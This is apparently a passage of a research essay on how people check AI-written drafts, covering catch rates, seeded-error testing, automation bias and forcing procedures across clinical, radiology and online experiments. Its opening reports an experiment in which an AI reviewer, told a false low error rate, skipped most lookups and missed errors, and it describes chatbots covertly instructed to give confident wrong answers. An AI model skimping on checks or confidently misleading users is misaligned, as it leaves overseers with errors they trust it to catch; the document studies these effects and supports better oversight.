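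Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which (30%) contained an error, but told it that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookup in 29 of the 40 reviews and caught the error in only 3 of the 12 faulty drafts, which left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, it checked every one of the same drafts and caught the error in all 12. Based on the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

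A warning made little difference. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, and missed errors only when it hadn't looked at such a line. People are probably less consistent, since they can look at a contradiction without noticing it. They are also rarely told the error rate or a price for each mistake. Instead, they form an impression from earlier drafts or from what colleagues say about the system, and the experiment can't show how strongly a wrong impression would affect them.

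### Drafts that took as long as writing

Some of the best field evidence on the verification burden comes from hospitals. Patients send clinicians many messages through online portals, and an LLM can draft replies for clinicians to edit. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a Dartmouth news article about an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, reports that physicians may spend more time editing such drafts than they would writing the replies themselves.

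The paper behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower claim, that drafts from the best models would save about a quarter of the edits. The researchers set aside 144,000 of the conversations for training and built their tests from the remaining 2,000. They had LLMs draft replies, then used another model to estimate how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into a reply that a clinician had written. They didn't time anyone editing, which Dartmouth describes as future work.

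A saving of a quarter is about the same as the 24% the researchers found when they treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The measure therefore counts ordinary differences between clinicians as edits, although a clinician might happily send a good draft that differs from what she would have written. It also leaves out the time she spends reading and checking a draft that needs no changes. The true burden could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

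The comparison shows more about what the drafts lacked. For a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux, the AI's draft said that the drug might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Without extra guidance or training, about 2% of the smaller models' drafts in the study included a question about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. A clinician who receives a fluent paragraph about diet has to think of the missing question herself.

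Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed replies at a Dutch university hospital. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies, starting each from either a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. The median reply took 157 seconds from a blank page and 153 seconds when the clinician used a substantial part of the draft, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using a draft shortened the writing from 88 seconds to 74, but clinicians took 53 seconds to start replying, compared with 34 seconds from a blank page, which cancelled most of the gain. When clinicians opened a draft and discarded most of it, the median was 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in these groups may have differed.

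An earlier study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, similarly found that reading time increased, reply time did not change, and replies got longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes the measured time savings as inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

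Newer models may change this. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without telling them which system had written each draft. On a four-point scale of editing effort, where lower means less effort, drafts from a hospital-managed system using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.41, against 2.38 for drafts from the hospital's record software. The ratings are the clinicians' impressions of effort, and the researchers did not measure editing time.

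### Drafts that saved time

Radiologists have saved more time. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital system where an AI model drafted X-ray reports for radiologists to verify and edit. The researchers compared 11,980 of these reports with an equal number that the same radiologists had completed before they had the model. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, while radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no clear change in reporting time.

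The researchers also checked for a loss of quality by having other radiologists rate 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. The raters found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with the model and 16 of the earlier ones. The study wasn't randomised, and a sample of 800 could miss a small increase in serious errors. Still, it measured both time and quality and found a net saving.

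It also casts doubt on a rule of thumb from the Dartmouth work. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, told the university that the benefit would probably not be substantial until physicians were editing less than 30% of the drafts' content. The radiologists typically made changes equivalent to 31% of the words in a draft about a chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. They still saved time, and the researchers found no evidence that the saving differed between the two types. This is probably because a radiologist has to study the X-ray anyway, so the evidence needed to check each sentence is already on the screen.

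Something similar may explain the results for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The doctor was in the room and can check much of the note from memory. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* analysed more than 10,000 emergency visits and found that scribes reduced documentation time by 72.6 seconds per visit, or 28%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, combined results from studies of AI-drafted clinical notes. Documentation time fell moderately even when clinicians reviewed and edited the drafts, and the notes were at least as good as manual ones. But none of the 23 studies they reviewed was randomised, and most had serious weaknesses.

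Spending less time on documentation does not necessarily shorten the appointment. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a simulation of primary care in which documentation fell from 36.3% of the appointment to 11.2%, but appointments were not significantly shorter overall. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* and found mixed effects on workload, sometimes within one study. In a study of brain scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 seconds to 53, but AI-drafted conclusions took longer to edit.

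There is less evidence about office documents. Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing study is the most encouraging of the experiments that Lijo summarises. The people using AI in it took 40% less time and their grades were 18% higher. In *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the software company Glean, workers report saving 11 hours a week. Such estimates can be badly wrong. When the research organisation METR timed experienced programmers in early 2025, the programmers took 19% longer with AI, and their estimates of its effect were off by about 40 percentage points.

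Lijo also calculates how much a full review limits the time saved. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, it said that AI models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. On a subset of these tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the task themselves and 109 minutes to review someone else's output. Even if the drafts were instant and perfect, an expert who reviewed every one would work only 404 ÷ 109 = 3.7 times as fast. For GPT-5, Lijo puts the speedup between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how much work it takes to repair a failed draft. Even the lower figure saves time, but the calculation assumes that the reviewer misses nothing.

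The radiology result is only partly encouraging for the officer, because checking her briefing as thoroughly as a radiologist checks a report would mean reading all eighty pages.

### Measuring the catch rate

Without measuring, a manager can't tell whether reviewers catch 60% of errors or 30%, and in the opening example this determines whether the AI drafts are worth having. The usual method is to use seeded errors, which someone plants on purpose. The "reliance drills" mentioned earlier could work in this way:

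1. Collect drafts that someone has verified thoroughly against their sources.
2. Plant errors in some of them, and keep a list of what and where they are.
3. Mix these drafts into the reviewers' normal work, without marking them.
4. Score the wrong items and the correct items separately.

The catch rate is the share of wrong items that reviewers flag, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items they flag by mistake. The false rejection rate makes it possible to spot anyone who rejects everything.

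Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. Putting those two values into the expected-time model gives 43 and 26 minutes. Both are below the 52 minutes for writing the document oneself, so the test is precise enough to choose between checking an AI draft and writing the document. Showing whether a new procedure has raised the catch rate from 60% to 70% would take more planted errors, because halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many.

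The interval also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If they come from four reviewers, one of whom is careless, the real uncertainty is greater.

Managers may prefer to track overall accuracy, the share of all items that a reviewer judges correctly, but this can rise while the catch rate falls. In the following invented example, reviewers judge 1,000 claims in each of two months, and 20 of each month's claims are wrong.

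| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |
| Correct claims wrongly rejected, of 980 | 49 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 97.4% |

The reviewers look better in June because they have almost stopped objecting to claims. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would score 98%.

Better drafts can also hide a decline in the catch rate. If the share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 2% while the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the share of documents that go out with an error drops from 4% to 1.6%. Complaints decrease, and the review appears to work well. In the cost model, a 10-minute check now brings the expected total to about 20 minutes, compared with 12 for sending the drafts unchecked. It might be right to shorten or drop the check, but knowing that requires measuring both the error rate and the catch rate.

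### What a run of clean drafts proves

Measuring the error rate, p, requires an audit, in which someone compares drafts with their sources thoroughly enough to find every error. If the audit finds none, p may still be well above zero. The chance that n independent drafts are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in n drafts therefore shows with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

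After thirty accurate briefings, the officer can therefore say that fewer than about 10% of briefings contain a serious error. The opening example had that error rate, and skipping the check there lost 60 minutes per document. The 10% limit also assumes that she caught every serious error in the thirty briefings. If she catches only 60% of errors, finding none in thirty briefings is compatible with an error rate of almost 16%.

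If a check catches 60% of errors and each missed error wastes 600 minutes, a 10-minute check stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below about 2.8%. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 107 audits that find no errors, all on the same kind of document. The count should start again after the AI system is updated, because the new version may have a different error rate.

The audits sometimes justify skipping the review. In Lijo's experiment, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. A full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. In a separate comparison, the AI reviewer checked every line of 20 of these drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the briefs alone.

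### How planted errors differ from real ones

A catch rate for planted errors applies to real errors only if the two are similar. Lijo intended to compare them, but the drafter made no real errors. Catch rates varied widely even among the planted errors. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which one company's figure replaced another's, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A substituted figure appears twice in the brief, so the reviewer has a clue in the text itself. An organisation could raise its measured catch rate by planting more errors of this kind.

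A tester usually plants an error by changing one detail in a finished text, and the rest of the text may then contradict it. If the tester changes £4.2 million to £2.4 million in one paragraph, a later sentence about cost per household may no longer fit. An LLM that makes the same mistake may carry it through the whole briefing. LLMs' inventions also tend to be plausible, like the inferences about patients in the Beijing consent forms, whereas a tester in a hurry may invent something a specialist would notice at once.

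Changed numbers and names are easy to plant and score, so they tend to dominate such tests. Omissions are harder, because the tester has to remove a point the reader needs and count the omission as caught only if the reviewer names the missing point. A misleading overall impression is harder still, because experts may disagree about whether there is a fault.

Test conditions also differ from ordinary work. Reviewers who suspect they are being tested are likely to read more carefully. Tests tend to contain many more errors than real drafts, because otherwise they would take too long. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Both differences probably make the measured catch rate too high.

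The best test material is the organisation's own past mistakes. Errors that escaped review and were found later are realistic, though they exclude any that nobody has noticed yet. Testers can plant these errors in similar drafts, spread them over several weeks of normal work and report a separate catch rate for each kind. They must also remove every planted error before a document is released, including those the reviewers missed.

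## How automation bias and inattention let errors through

Catch rates can be low even when professionals check drafts about their own subject. In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the replies contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

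- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the four wrong drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each error, 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis, and only one physician addressed all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

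Between seven and nine physicians sent each wrong draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited it without correcting the error. Edits are therefore weak evidence that someone has checked the content.

All the physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Neither summary names the model that wrote the drafts. No replies were sent to real patients, and clinicians may take more care when they are. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians made little use of AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that physicians kept the pleasantries in GPT-4's drafts but made substantive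 changes elsewhere. Both findings concern edits rather than errors caught, and some of Biro's physicians also edited the drafts that contained errors.

### Wrong advice, right advice and no advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to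 consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If so, the difference was probably larger on the three altered cases, because both groups had sound advice on the other three.

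The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead physicians who had taken the course. But it compared physicians given wrong advice with physicians given right advice, so some of the difference may exist because ChatGPT helped the control group. Without a third group working alone, we can't tell how much. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a behavioural remedy.

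*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people working alone. Its three experiments, with a total of 1,372 participants, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, always with confidence.

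In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

The 80% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is the fairer measure, and it includes the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. Right answers helped more than wrong ones hurt, so people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, slightly more than people working alone. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also did better overall with an aid, even though it led them into new errors.

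Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately delegates a task, as with a calculator. Across the three experiments, when participants had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7%. But the classification depends on the final answer, so someone who worked hard on a puzzle and then found the chatbot convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer at once.

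The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI help, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed bad advice about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%), but those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one under the limit. The drainage officer's deadline might similarly leave her as suspicious as before but with less time to find the correct figure.

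In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. Someone checking a briefing can also consult a source, whereas these participants could check answers only by reasoning.

### Confidence and the missing "I don't know"

Readers are more likely to look up a claim when they feel unsure about it, so anything that reduces their doubt can also make them less likely to check. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, they were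 about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, the answers they were more confident in were more often correct.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied doubt more directly. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the LLM they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. The table gives the share of questions participants declined to answer when no money was at stake.

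| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: stored answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: stored answers on request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: stored answers on request, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: stored answers displayed automatically | 35% | 1% |

Without AI, participants in experiments 2 to 4 answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. With AI, they answered more questions but got only 9.2% right. Some must have accepted the model's wrong answer when they knew the correct one or could have worked it out. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

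Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and if they had found chatbots reliable on other film questions, it was reasonable to think a chatbot's answer was better than none. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

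The fourth experiment is the closest to reviewing a draft, because an AI-written briefing also supplies answers that its reader did not ask for. The officer may not know who owns the culvert under the station road. If the briefing left the question open, she would know she had to find out. When it names an owner, she may not notice that she is relying entirely on the draft.

### Checking figures against a source

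The participants in those experiments had to produce answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to verification. Their experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, had 2,784 participants. Each saw tables from ten company reports. Each table came with a sentence giving the company's greenhouse gas emissions for a certain year and category "according to the AI", and participants had to judge whether the figure was correct. The rules for judging it were at the bottom of the same screen.

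The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand instead of running an AI model, and based the errors on ones that LLMs had made in earlier work. They varied three conditions independently and scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one | They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, when they had to enter a replacement |
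| Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus | No meaningful difference |

Having to enter a replacement lowered both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. Someone looking only at accuracy would therefore miss the drop in the catch rate. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge the figures and correct them.

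Attitudes to AI seemed to matter more than any of the three conditions. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those with favourable attitudes, though they also rejected more correct figures. The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable attitudes.

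This evidence alone doesn't justify hiring reviewers for their scepticism. Attitudes were not assigned at random, so sceptics may have other traits that help them find errors. The mix of figures also favoured sceptics, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If only one in fifty were wrong, a sceptic's false rejections would matter much more.

Participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the rules to recognize. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong unless the reader knew there are two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity.

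The officer's £2.4 million is a digit error, a kind of error Beck's participants usually caught when the right number was in front of them. They would probably have had far more trouble with a sentence that misinterpreted the engineers' conclusion about the embankment. Wrong figures didn't generally slow participants down, as they spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones.

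### Money and feedback

If people miss errors because they aren't trying, paying them for accuracy should help them catch more. Beck's bonus had no clear effect, but it was small and most participants had no chance of winning it. The researchers also suspect that participants were already doing their best on a hard task.

Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for a withheld one. In the second experiment, they explained these rules once, and people with AI were no more willing to withhold an answer. In the third, they repeated the rules with every question, and the share of withheld answers rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. Participants also asked for the AI's advice less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%.

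In the fourth experiment, participants who were playing for money and saw the AI's answer automatically got 14% of the questions right, withheld an answer on 7%, and got 79% wrong. They lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, while people without AI lost less than a cent.

Shaw and Nave found a larger improvement in their third experiment, with 450 participants. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, still well below the 64.2% that people with the same incentives scored on puzzles without AI.

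The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which one helped. Feedback seems more likely to explain at least part of the difference, since it let people discover that the chatbot was unreliable. Offices rarely provide this feedback, so if the officer approves a wrong date, she may hear about it months later or never.

### Why readers miss errors

Several mechanisms could explain these results, some with much better evidence than others. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, while others saw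 one that deserved less than 5. The researchers had set the grade themselves but attributed it to either a colleague or an AI grader.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised grade was from the fair one. When the original grade was too harsh, teachers deferred to it more if they thought it came from an AI, leaving a gap 22% larger. When it was too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference. In a further analysis, the researchers attributed more than half of the effect for harsh grades to teachers seeing the algorithm as more able and more responsible when it was harsh. This explanation is less secure than the main result because the researchers did not randomise what teachers thought of the algorithm.

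The AI label explains only part of the effect. The gap was 22% larger under that label, so there was also a gap under the colleague label, which means some teachers left a colleague's harsh grade partly uncorrected too. Anchoring would explain this, although teachers may also have had their own ideas about what the answers deserved. Among the automatic answers in Marcoccia's fourth experiment, correct responses fell from 27% to 7% when the AI's answer was on the screen, which is further evidence that a suggestion displaces people's own answers.

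People may also gather less evidence once they have an answer. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information" or to think carefully about what they have. That conclusion came from flight simulator studies, which are still better evidence on this point than the recent LLM experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Beck's participants avoided the work of entering a new figure, but they already had the evidence they needed in front of them.

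The evidence that early correct output builds misplaced trust is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

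| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions often enough to misjudge most of those mammograms. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from the study whether those ten caused the deference. Beck and colleagues varied the first three suggestions and found no effect, though three may be too few to create trust. They cite earlier work in which people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Nobody in these experiments saw a record of accuracy nearly as long as the officer's thirty accurate briefings.

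Fluent writing is perhaps the most popular explanation for why people accept AI errors, and the least tested. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that the studies it identified did not test directly. Marcoccia and colleagues offer it as one possible reason for their results, along with trust in AI and the convenience of having an answer ready. To separate fluency from the other two, researchers would have to give people the same wrong content in polished and clumsy wording. Fluency can't be necessary, though, because Beck's participants accepted many errors in suggestions that were single plain sentences, and the radiologists accepted many when they saw only a category.

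### When people don't defer

In some settings, people hardly seem to defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assists with medical consultations. To check whether physicians were simply adopting PreA's assessments, the researchers tested whether clinical notes from consultations with PreA could be told apart from notes written without it. The classification was close to guesswork (F1 score 0.57, P = 0.81). There was also no significant difference in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

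The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of LLM content. It is good evidence that physicians weren't copying in any distinctive way, and unlike most of the other experiments, it comes from real consultations. But the notes would also look alike if PreA usually reached the conclusions physicians would have reached anyway. The comparison can't give a catch rate, because no errors were seeded. The physicians also had the patient in front of them, while someone approving a summary may have seen only the summary.

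Professional knowledge may explain some of the disagreement between studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers research on AI systems that explain their advice, counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias.

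Biro's physicians are hard to fit into this account, because they were experts doing a familiar task and still missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts. This may be because no real patient was at risk. In ordinary practice, doctors catch many machine errors. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. That is a much better catch rate than in Biro's simulation, though about one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result.

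Experts can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both may be misreading it. The AI in this study was an image-reading system, not an LLM. Dratsch's radiologists gave too much weight to AI suggestions about mammograms, so experts with the evidence in front of them can evidently err in either direction.

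### Rare errors and better models

People searching for something that rarely appears tend to miss it when it does. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual searches. It is a concern in airport security and cancer screening, where nearly every bag or scan is clear. When targets are rare, searchers get used to answering "no" and may stop looking too soon.

Reading a draft for errors is also a search for something rare, but it requires understanding the text as well as looking at it, so the size of the effect could be different. In a passage quoted by Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues note that complacency increases with reliability, and suggest that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Yet four of the 18 drafts were wrong, a far higher rate than an organisation would accept from a system in daily use. None of the experiments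 on AI text described here varied the overall error rate to see whether the catch rate changed with it.

If the effect does apply, better models will lower the catch rate by making errors rarer. They could also lower it by removing the easy errors first, even if readers check just as carefully. Suppose readers catch 80% of copying errors, such as swapped digits, and 30% of interpretation errors, which is close to what Beck and colleagues measured. The error counts in the following example are invented.

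| Errors in 1,000 drafts | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | 60 | 10 |
| Errors of interpretation | 40 | 30 |
| Caught by the reader | 60 of 100 (60%) | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| Escaped | 40 | 23 |

The newer model's documents are better, although readers catch a smaller share of its errors while paying as much attention as before. Even if readers caught none of the newer model's errors, 40 would remain, the same number as remain after readers review the older model's documents.

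However, total harm goes up if the 23 errors the reader misses with the newer model are, on average, more than about 1.7 times as harmful as the 40 missed before. That could happen if the remaining errors are mostly misread conclusions and missing warnings, and the ones that disappeared were mostly typos. The reader would also be less useful when the model is given an unusual document and makes many more mistakes than normal, because, as Bainbridge warned, skill fades without practice.

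## Procedures that keep the reader's own judgement in the check

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. Doctors used it before AI advice was common, for example when they had to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. The simplest version for the drainage officer is to write down what she expects to find in the briefing before she opens it. If her note reads "repairs: over £4 million", the draft's figure of £2.4 million will contradict it, and she will find it harder to decide that she misremembered.

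### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers tried three ways of making people think:

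- Participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to request it.

Other participants saw the suggestion at once or had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
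| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | no AI | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, but they did not improve overall accuracy. These averages imply that people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Some of them apparently rejected good advice that they would otherwise have accepted. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple delay.

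Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong they performed best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. Average trust and preference were slightly lower for the forcing designs, but not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its best replacement) from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers the share went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The high scorers were also the ones who liked the forcing designs less.

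Later work with LLMs also suggests that order matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when an LLM's explanation came first.

But having their own answer only partly protects readers from an LLM's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions both unaided and with an LLM. When a physician's unaided answer was right and the LLM's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%) and otherwise switched to a wrong one.

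Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants, but a written first answer may well become an anchor too.

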